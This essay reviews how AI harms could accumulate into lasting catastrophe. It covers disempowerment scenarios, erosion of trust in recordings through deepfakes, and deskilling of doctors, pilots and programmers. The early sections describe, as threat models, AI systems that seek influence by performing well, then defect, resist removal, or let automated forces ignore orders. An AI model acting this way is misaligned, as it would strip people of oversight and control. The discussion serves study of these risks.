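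Nobody has to die in this scenario, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only if people can't escape it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to explain why they might not. In Clarke's account, correction comes late because anyone who gives up the systems loses out to competitors, the people who profit from them lobby against restrictions, and the evidence is ambiguous, since every easily measured indicator is improving. The loss could become permanent if society could no longer function without the systems, or if the systems themselves opposed any change.

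Clarke compares this with the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with the others, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict, and Māori lost much of their control over their future. The comparison fits the early stages well, but the later losses required an opponent with its own aims, which software that reduces complaints may not have.

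In Christiano's other story, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, since people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thinks it very plausible that it would by default.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", influence-seeking systems mostly behave well at first. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its owners' money and disappears. If people are good at dealing with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into larger reforms. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once, and the influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate. A war,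 a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some of them to fail, and the growing disturbance causes others to fail.

Christiano's ending resembles Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, but the loss would last because the influence-seeking systems remain after the crisis and people probably can't get rid of them. Nothing similar in Kasirzadeh's story stops the survivors from rebuilding. Christiano adds that the same loss could come without any visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order one day and their automated forces ignored it.

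In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes because almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world wouldn't want them rolled back.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Both of Christiano's stories depend on a technical failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if each AI system did what its operators asked.

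They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions have never been able to work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Companies need workers, as well as customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have also been limited by their dependence on people, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

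AI could end this dependence one decision at a time. A firm whose staff check every decision loses business to a firm that lets software decide. Young people don't train for work they expect machines to take over, and the resulting shortage of trained people speeds up the change. As wages shrink, consumers lose influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that uses machines for policing has less to fear from unhappy citizens. If AI systems pass ideas to one another, an ideology can survive the ruin of the people who hold it.

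All this could happen while people grow richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People would then have twice as much as before but much less influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

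Hardly any step in gradual disempowerment is a harm in the usual sense. A cheaper product or a quicker permit decision is an improvement for the customer. But dependence on AI accumulates, so this scenario stretches the idea of accumulating harms to cover changes that nobody would report as harmful.

Kulveit and colleagues explain how using one institution to correct the harms of another could backfire. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. The payments would keep people from starving, but would also make them dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to shield citizens from harmful AI-made culture also has power over what they read and watch.

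Institutions can also damage one another directly. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to. In the model of two coupled systems, the decline was unstoppable only when the links were strong enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe many links but, like Kasirzadeh, don't estimate their strength.

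Their most direct historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such a state can keep the elite and the army loyal by sharing the money with them. There are exceptions such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is a firm democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. No country has ever stopped needing its people's labour altogether, so the central claim goes well beyond the historical record. Some critics also think such scenarios underrate how strongly people would resist.

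### Would loyal AI systems prevent the loss?

In online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, critics raised an objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Suppose that engineers can make capable AI systems that are completely loyal to individual people. Before shareholders or politicians approved a new arrangement, they would ask their AI advisers whether it would make them lose power. If it would, self-interest alone would lead them to refuse. Very few people might end up with power, but humans would still hold it, so the critics doubt that the loss would be existential.

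One of the paper's authors replied that even loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which choices that are sensible for each party leave everyone worse off. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make irrevocable commitments that rule out a settlement. The author said they were unsure which was more likely, and thought the disagreement depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

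Another participant defended the paper with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and only the more powerful one survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but requires that the team's humans stay in charge. Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in charge. A critic asked why only one team should survive, and the result depends on that assumption. If the requirement barely weakens Team B, and the weaker team keeps most of what it has, Team B's humans still control a good deal.

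Even if the critics are right, the world they describe may not be safe. Rule by a few shareholders and officials with loyal AI systems would be what Bales calls extreme power concentration, which he thinks could destroy humanity's potential if it lasted. The critics also assume that the important systems serve individuals, but companies and states develop and deploy most of them now, and a system loyal to a company needn't be loyal to any particular person in it.

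### Why a halt in progress might not be enough

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that powerful AI would destroy humanity and then ask what could save it. Their answers are a technical limit on what AI can do, a cultural decision to ban it, successful alignment, or perfect safety measures. In a reply, Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that this list works much better for decisive risk than for accumulative risk.

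In their model, the danger ends if AI reaches a technical limit. Vredenburgh points out that accumulative risk comes from AI spreading through connected institutions without suitable safeguards, which doesn't require superhuman systems. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies and governments could keep installing existing systems for decades. A halt would still reduce the risk, because people would have time to learn how those systems fail and catch up on repairs.

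The three philosophers also think that a serious accident is the most promising way to get a ban. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risk, but replies that an accumulating weakness may not cause a serious accident until it is too late. She compares this to banks before the financial crisis, which for decades held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to bring stricter rules.

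After the crisis, central banks began to rely on stress tests of how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. These tests don't have to predict when a shock will come, so they are a better answer to the objection about complexity than Kasirzadeh's. The example is less useful for judging permanence, because the banking system recovered.

Even careful regulators could miss this kind of danger. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, they should reject any policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose they set the limit at 1%, and each new use of AI adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Each use passes on its own, but if the risks are independent, a thousand uses together carry a chance of about 9.5%, far over the limit. Vredenburgh observes that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge decisions one at a time or together, and that politicians' short-sightedness over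 climate change gives little hope that they will judge them together.

### How the scenarios differ

The scenarios differ on whether catastrophe requires a shock, whether it requires misaligned AI (AI that pursues something its users don't intend), and what people would permanently lose.

| Scenario | Is a trigger needed? | Must the AI be misaligned? | What becomes irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
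| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Yes | No | The collapse of civilisation |
| Bales's interacting harms | No | Only for a deliberate AI takeover | Control by a small elite or by AI systems |
| Christiano's "whimper" | No | Yes, it pursues measurable stand-ins | The loss of human influence over society's direction |
| Christiano's "bang" | Usually | Yes, it seeks influence | Control by AI systems that people can't remove |
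| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | No | No | The loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states |

A remedy for one scenario may do nothing for another. Solving alignment would remove the cause of both of Christiano's stories, but criminals could still attack power grids with obedient AI, and companies could still replace their workers with it. Stronger power grids would make the perfect storm less likely, but they wouldn't slow gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any blackouts.

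The argument that a catastrophe would be permanent is strongest for scenarios where AI systems or a ruling group would prevent a reversal. It is weakest for the perfect storm, where survivors would face terrible conditions but nobody would be trying to stop them from recovering.

Gradual disempowerment lies between the two. Competition is the main obstacle to reversing it, because a country that put people back in charge of its economy and army would fall behind countries that didn't. Rivals can sometimes agree to limit a competition, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some nuclear weapons, so competition alone makes a reversal difficult but not impossible. It would become impossible if people could no longer make their governments reach and keep such an agreement by voting, using their money or withholding their labour.

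## Is trust in recorded evidence wearing away?

Kasirzadeh and Bales both assume that many small deceptions can damage something a society relies on to repair other harms. Recordings are a good test of this assumption because AI can now make convincing fake video and audio cheaply, and researchers have begun to measure how people react.

A deepfake is a video, picture or sound recording that AI has generated or altered to show something that never happened. Most deepfakes do limited harm. In 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden urged them not to vote. The consultant behind the calls faced criminal charges and a large fine (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026, *Deepest Fakes*). It is harder to tell whether thousands of such episodes make people less able to learn from recordings, including genuine ones.

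### How recordings keep people honest

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) argues that there are two ways recordings make it more reasonable to rely on this testimony.

One use of recorded evidence is to correct a false account after the fact. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial in public. Then he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him,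 and he resigned.

The other way is deterrence, which Rini thinks matters more. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have caught it, so even a dishonest person has a reason to be careful. After Donald Trump dismissed the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and many observers concluded that Comey was more credible than Trump. As FBI director, Comey would have known that a president might be recording him, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth.

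Deterrence can weaken even if nobody is fooled by a fake, because speakers who expect to get away with calling a real recording a deepfake have less to fear from lying. Rini predicts a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which somebody can reasonably challenge a recording that would once have settled the matter. Each dispute would make the next recording easier to doubt. She wrote this in 2020, when deepfakes were still fairly crude, and called her claims about the consequences speculative.

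### What each fake costs the genuine recordings

Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. On his account, a video carries information about an event only to the extent that the video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes narrow this difference by making it more likely that a video exists of an event that never happened.

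Suppose people make 1,000 accusations of bribery, of which 100 are true. Before seeing any evidence, an observer should give each accusation a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that a video turns up in 99% of the true cases but, because faking is difficult, in only 1% of the false ones. A video is then 99 times as likely to appear if the bribe happened as if it didn't, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. There would be 99 genuine videos and 9 fakes, so someone who sees a video can be about 92% confident that it is genuine.

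Now suppose faking gets easier and a video turns up in 11% of the false cases. There are still 99 genuine videos, but also 99 fakes. The likelihood ratio falls to 9, and an observer who sees a video can be only 50% confident that it is genuine.

No single fake caused this loss of confidence. The tenth fake lowers confidence from 91.7% to 90.8%, which nobody would notice, and it takes 90 fakes to lower it from 91.7% to 50%. Each fake harms the person it shows, and this is the harm that victims report. Each fake also makes all 99 genuine videos slightly less credible, and most of the people who made or need those videos will never hear of it.

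In this example, confidence declines smoothly, with no threshold, and it would return by the same path if fakes became rare again. Any lasting loss would have to come from how people and institutions respond.

Corroboration can restore much of the evidential value that a single recording has lost. If two independent videos each have a likelihood ratio of 9, their combined ratio is 81, which raises a 10% chance to 90%. In 2016, when a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager Corey Lewandowski of grabbing her arm, the campaign replied that no camera had captured the incident. Other reporters then found two videos, taken from different angles. Rini worries that someone with the right software could now fake both angles overnight. A second video would then add almost nothing unless somebody could show that it came from a separate source.

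The likelihood ratio also differs between sources. It is higher for footage from a news agency that fires people for faking than for a clip from an anonymous account, and a flood of anonymous fakes needn't change that. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a reply to Fallis, likewise defends the robustness of photographs and videos, and treats them as continuous with other means of getting information.

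Fallis's account lets us separate the value of recordings from people's trust in them. If half of all videos are fake, people are right to become more sceptical. The change does harm if trust falls further than the evidence warrants, so that people reject good evidence, or if it falls too little, so that they believe fakes. A survey showing that trust in videos has fallen wouldn't reveal which of these was happening. Studies that test how people react to recordings known to be genuine are more useful.

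### Doubt about genuine videos

People can no longer learn much about whether a video is real by looking closely at it. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, showed 40 adults a mix of real and AI-generated five-second clips of scenes such as a match going into a glass of water, with no identifiable people. Participants judged 66.4% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook about 36% of the AI clips for real and about 31% of the real clips for AI. A real clip was therefore only 1.9 times as likely as a fake to be judged real, which makes a viewer's judgment very weak evidence. The fakes came from a Google model released in October 2025, and newer models have probably made the task harder.

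Eye-tracking also showed that participants who were trying to spot AI searched the picture for oddities and paid less attention to what was happening in it.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. The share of fakes among the speeches made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. People who see many fakes may therefore judge individual videos as accurately as before, though they could still feel less sure of the genuine ones.

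*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara et al., 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested this more directly. The researchers split 100 participants into two groups, one that watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos and one that watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgements and less social connection. Labelling AI videos evidently doesn't stop doubt from spreading to genuine ones. But the study was small and measured only immediate reactions, so it doesn't show whether the doubt lasted even a day.

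An accusation can have a similar effect even when nothing has been faked. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people an authentic political speech and told some of them that it was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the speech less credible but didn't change people's views on the policy. The effect was still there three days later among the 788 people who returned for the second round. Participants found the more extreme accusations less believable than the milder ones.

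Genuine footage can also lose credibility because it looks bad. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In one, 333 Americans watched a short educational video, and those who saw it with a ghostly double image found its message less credible. In another, visible flaws in deepfakes had the same effect. If viewers treat flaws as a sign of faking, they could find a shaky phone video of a real event less convincing than a polished fake.

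There is better evidence on how long the harm from a fake lasts, though it concerns politicians' reputations rather than trust in recordings. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the US Capitol rioters or a moderate Dutch politician seemed to attack immigrants. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, most viewers suspected something was wrong but still thought less of the politicians. Fact-checks lowered belief in the videos without repairing the reputations. Among Americans, a second viewing made the damage worse. Most of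 the damage had faded by the end of the week.

In the damage model described earlier, this is a high repair rate, so a steady flow of fakes would not make the damage grow without limit. But someone who sees several fakes a day may never have a week without them, as the participants did.

### Does lying about a recording pay?

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake. During the 2024 campaign, Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. Experiments have so far produced conflicting results on whether such claims persuade people who wouldn't otherwise have doubted the evidence.

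Schiff and colleagues published the first series in 2025. They showed Americans embarrassing statements by former politicians, as text or video, sometimes followed by the politician's reply. Grohmann, Halle and Appel summarise the results in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Politicians who called text evidence disinformation won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. When the evidence was video, pointing out how common disinformation had become won no more support than silence, though blaming political opponents for the video may have helped a little.

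Grohmann and colleagues suspected that this result was too reassuring, partly because half of the videos were already somewhat familiar to participants. They ran their own experiment in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Each person watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and saw an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed the video was a deepfake.

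Politicians who lied scored much higher on leadership ability than those who apologised, at about 4.2 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated, by 0.94 points on another seven-point scale.

This greater doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings, 0.20 of 1.22 points. Most of the rest may have come from not admitting to being drunk at work. Almost any denial might do better than an apology, including one that blamed the slurring on medication. Lying about a video may earn a politician higher ratings than apologising for it, but no higher than keeping quiet. The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so its result is compatible with the earlier one.

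Doubt appears to have been high already. Participants who had just read the politician admit to and apologize for one of the two videos were still, on average, unsure whether the video was real. They rated it 4.09 on the manipulation scale, where 4 meant undecided. The researchers had defined deepfakes for them just before asking the question, which may have made them suspicious.

In this study, false deepfake claims did not reduce trust in the media. People who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and distrust of the media could just as well have caused the suspicion.

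### Deepfakes and false alarms in Sudan

In experiments, people judge recordings of strangers that have no consequences for them. Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023, and both sides have tried to shape what the public believes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how Sudanese people responded online to recordings that were fake and to recordings that someone merely claimed were fake.

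In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an audio recording in which the army's commander seemed to order attacks on civilians. Fact-checkers found that AI had generated it. Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. The most common reason for distrust was the presenter himself, and only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed counted had to do with AI. Other commenters accepted the recording as real and argued that the orders were justified. The distrust therefore doesn't show that these people are hard to fool, and they might have been much more likely to believe a fake from a source they liked.

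The other recording was genuine. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked conversation by claiming that his opponents had made it with AI. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his statement and 1.9% accepted it, so he gained almost no liar's dividend. But commenters most often argued that the recording was too elaborate for AI at that time, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That was a good argument in 2023, but it has been getting weaker since. Other commenters relied on Ardol's reputation, which doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

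Doubt spread much further in the case of Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that any evidence to the contrary was AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Only 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest disbelieved it or weren't sure.

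Deepfakes were still rare in Sudanese feeds, so nearly half of these people doubted a genuine video without having seen many fakes. Mohamed attributes this mainly to motivated reasoning, since many people wanted Hemedti to be dead. The possibility that the video was AI-generated gave them a respectable reason to keep believing he was. Similarly, when Gabon's President Ali Bongo appeared on video in 2018 after a stroke, his opponents said the footage was a deepfake. Rini thinks it was probably real and notes that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

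Neither case can show a decline, because nobody had asked the same people about similar videos before the war or the stroke. The comments on the two Sudanese posts are also a poor sample of the public, since they came from one platform and Mohamed chose the most popular ones. Her "distrust" category includes disagreement with the post's message as well as doubt about the recording. Still, Hemedti's case is the clearest sign that many people will dismiss a genuine recording of an important public fact.

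### Can courts cope with perfect fakes?

Courts would be among the first institutions to suffer if recordings stopped being reliable, but Diamantis and colleagues think courts would manage. They consider hypothetical "deepest fakes", deepfakes that are free to make and that no technical test can distinguish from authentic media. Many legal scholars have proposed using experts to identify deepfakes or making it a crime to produce them. Diamantis and colleagues object that these proposals assume a fake will always have a detectable flaw. A ban would also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech in the United States, because the technology has honest uses, such as restoring a cancer patient's voice.

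They answer that courts have always dealt with evidence that is easy to fake, the oldest kind being a witness's word. A lawyer can ask who made the recording, who has had the file since and whether it fits the other facts. The jury then weighs the recording with the other evidence. In the bribery example, a video that leaves the jury 50% sure the bribe happened could still contribute to a conviction. If independent bank records are five times as likely to exist when the bribe happened as when it didn't, they raise that figure to 83%.

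American judges can do much of this under existing rules. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 lets a witness with knowledge of an event confirm that a recording is what a party claims it to be, but an honest witness could vouch for a deepfake by mistake. At a discussion reported by Starling Lab (2026), the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn said that judges could read the rule more strictly, as some already do, without waiting for a new one. She added that courts have dealt with faked images before, from double-exposed photographs as early as the 1860s to Photoshop more recently.

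Diamantis and colleagues go further and argue that whatever protects courtrooms could protect the rest of society. This is less convincing. Courts can compel people to hand over files and answer questions under oath, and can spend months on a single dispute. A voter who sees a clip two days before an election can do none of this. Courts also depend on honest witnesses, and if Rini is right, the fear of being recorded helps keep them honest.

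A court that gives less weight to all recordings will wrongly convict fewer people on fake evidence, but it will also fail some people whose only evidence is a recording. Rini mentions smartphone videos of police brutality against Black Americans, which made a disbelieving public take the victims' accounts seriously.

### How newspapers contained earlier fakes

People have predicted the end of photographic evidence before. In 1869, after a photographer sold pictures of clients with the ghosts of their relatives, the New York *World* asked who could trust the accuracy of a photograph from then on. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) uses this history to argue that deepfakes are less of a break with the past than Rini thinks.

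Faking photographs and films was once normal. Photographers in the 19th century routinely combined one picture of the land with another of the sky. In 1871 Eugène Appert made and sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, using photographs of actors whose heads he had replaced. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and a magazine editor wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". In the 1920s a New York newspaper still illustrated scandals with staged composite photographs.

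Faked news photographs became less common after that, even though the technology for faking them didn't get worse. Habgood-Coote, following the historian Andie Tucher, credits a change in journalism. By the late 1890s, journalists were presenting themselves as people who reported facts, and "faker" had become an insult. News photographers then adopted the same standard, and manipulating a picture could end a photographer's career.

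He concludes that viewers have always relied on the whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on the rules that govern it, not just on the camera. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse, and the remedy is to enforce the rules. He also questions whether recordings are the foundation Rini describes. People may instead check many imperfect sources against one another, in which case weakening one would be less serious.

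Part of his case is out of date. In 2022 he could point to a deepfake of Ukraine's president whose head sat off-centre on its neck, and he stressed that making a good fake took skill and a lot of computing power. It now takes neither. His historical argument doesn't depend on fakes being hard to make, since photographs were also easy for anyone in the trade to fake.

Rini suggests that one reason decades of Photoshop did so little damage is that when a picture looked suspicious, people asked to see a video of the same event. There is no equivalent way to check a suspicious video. She also expects machine learning to make fakes so numerous that people give up trying to judge them and believe whatever suits them.

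The most important difference may be who publishes. Around 1900, a fairly small number of newspapers printed most of the pictures people saw, and they could fire a photographer who cheated. Someone who posts a fake from an anonymous account doesn't risk their job in this way. Professional rules can still make a newspaper's own footage trustworthy, but the public is then trusting the newspaper rather than the recording. If viewers believed a bystander's video only after a newspaper or government had vouched for it, bystanders couldn't easily use video to contradict those institutions.

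### Signed provenance records

A technical alternative is to prove where a recording came from. A camera that does this computes a short code from the contents of each file and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Editing software can add a signed note of each change. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public keys, and the check fails if someone has altered the file without logging the change. This works however good fakes become, because it doesn't depend on finding flaws in them.

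A valid signature proves only that a particular device produced the file. A faker can still get one for misleading footage by pointing a signing camera at a screen, stealing a key or filming actors. Mohamed says signing systems still have security flaws and gaps in their large-scale use, and she considers them unrealistic for Sudan in the near future.

Provenance records also make unsigned recordings less credible. If a third of the 99 genuine videos in the bribery example carried a valid signature, as did one of the 99 fakes, a viewer could be 97% confident in a signed video, since 33 of the 34 would be genuine. But only 66 of the 164 unsigned videos would be genuine, so confidence in those would fall from 50% to 40%. This hurts people with old phones, and witnesses who have good reason not to let a file be traced to their device. The harm would shrink as more cameras signed their files,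 and disappear only if nearly all of them did.

Habgood-Coote would see signed records as another attempt to solve a social problem with technology. He has a point, because a signature can't persuade someone who distrusts whoever issued the keys. Mohamed found that people in Sudan already accuse fact-checkers of bias when they don't like a result. But enforcing professional rules requires establishing who broke them, and a signed record would help with that.

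### Could people regain lost trust?

The evidence shows that people can easily come to doubt genuine recordings, but not that trust is in lasting decline. The experiments followed people for a week at most, and the surveys from Sudan have no earlier figures for comparison. Some results count against a decline, such as the overwhelming rejection of Ardol's lie and the unchanged trust in the media in the German experiment. The case that recordings are losing value is stronger, because it follows from the spread of cheap, convincing fakes. The size of the loss still depends on how many fakes circulate and where people get their videos.

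None of these studies tests whether people lie more once they stop fearing recordings, which is the effect Rini considers most important. She only suspects that recordings made people more honest. If they did, the loss of that honesty could be slow to reverse. More lying would make witnesses less reliable just when viewers needed them to vouch for videos. Removing the fakes also wouldn't immediately restore the habit of honesty, which would be a form of hysteresis.

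Even if trust in recordings is slow to return, its loss need not be permanent. People ran courts, newspapers and elections before the first sound recording was made in 1857. Rini replies that nobody alive has lived without recordings, and that 19th-century habits may not suit a world of instant communication. This is a reason to expect a difficult transition, and she claims little more than that. American newspapers took several decades to move from routine faking to a rule against it, so a recovery could take a generation or two.

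Society could probably recover from a loss of trust in recordings alone. The greater danger is that this distrust would slow efforts to repair other harms in the meantime. A government trying to prove that a dam is failing, or that a ceasefire has collapsed, would need longer to convince people if half of them thought the footage might be fake.

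## Does reliance on AI destroy skills that society would need again?

Repairing almost any kind of damage takes people who know how to do it. The country in the grid story failed because its engineers could no longer restart the system by hand. This is an example of deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the task.

Deskilling can happen in three ways. Trained people can get worse at something they no longer do, novices can finish their training without becoming competent, and a profession can lose everyone who could teach the skill. An engineer who hasn't restarted a power grid for ten years needs a refresher course, while an apprentice who never learned how needs a few years with someone who knows. If nobody who has done it is left, people have to work it out again from manuals and by trial and error, and they may not succeed. Only this third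 kind of loss may be permanent, and almost none of the research measures it.

### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

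Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before its introduction (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

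The result attracted wide attention, partly because there was so little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and suspects that the two groups of patients also differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. After the researchers adjusted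 for age, sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

Other details also suggest caution. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those centres had had a lucky few months beforehand. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062).

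Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it hard to believe that three months of occasional AI use destroyed an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the decline to doctors getting used to AI and becoming less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, the doctors could start looking carefully again much sooner than they could relearn what to look for.

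A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
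|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some individuals declined, but nearly as many improved. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp between 24% lower and 12% higher. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different growths.

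Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after the AI is removed. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after doctors started using AI, though without AI the doctors might have improved over those three years.

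### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have relied on automation for far longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away their automated systems one at a time. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with the autopilot and all related aids switched off, but most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft with few serious errors.

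The pilots had more trouble with the thinking. All had learned to navigate without the flight computer in their early training, but none still practised it. When they had to do it in the simulator, only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. The researchers then made every airspeed reading false. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

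A 1971 experiment found the same split in pilots who hadn't flown for four months. If the split also holds in other jobs, automation mostly spares practised movements but weakens the ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has gone wrong, which operators need when the automation fails.

Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Some of the failures might have been too difficult for pilots of any era. The pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, which suggests how people supervise a machine affects how much skill they retain. But it could also mean inattentive people make more mistakes.

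### Novices who never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17%), and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

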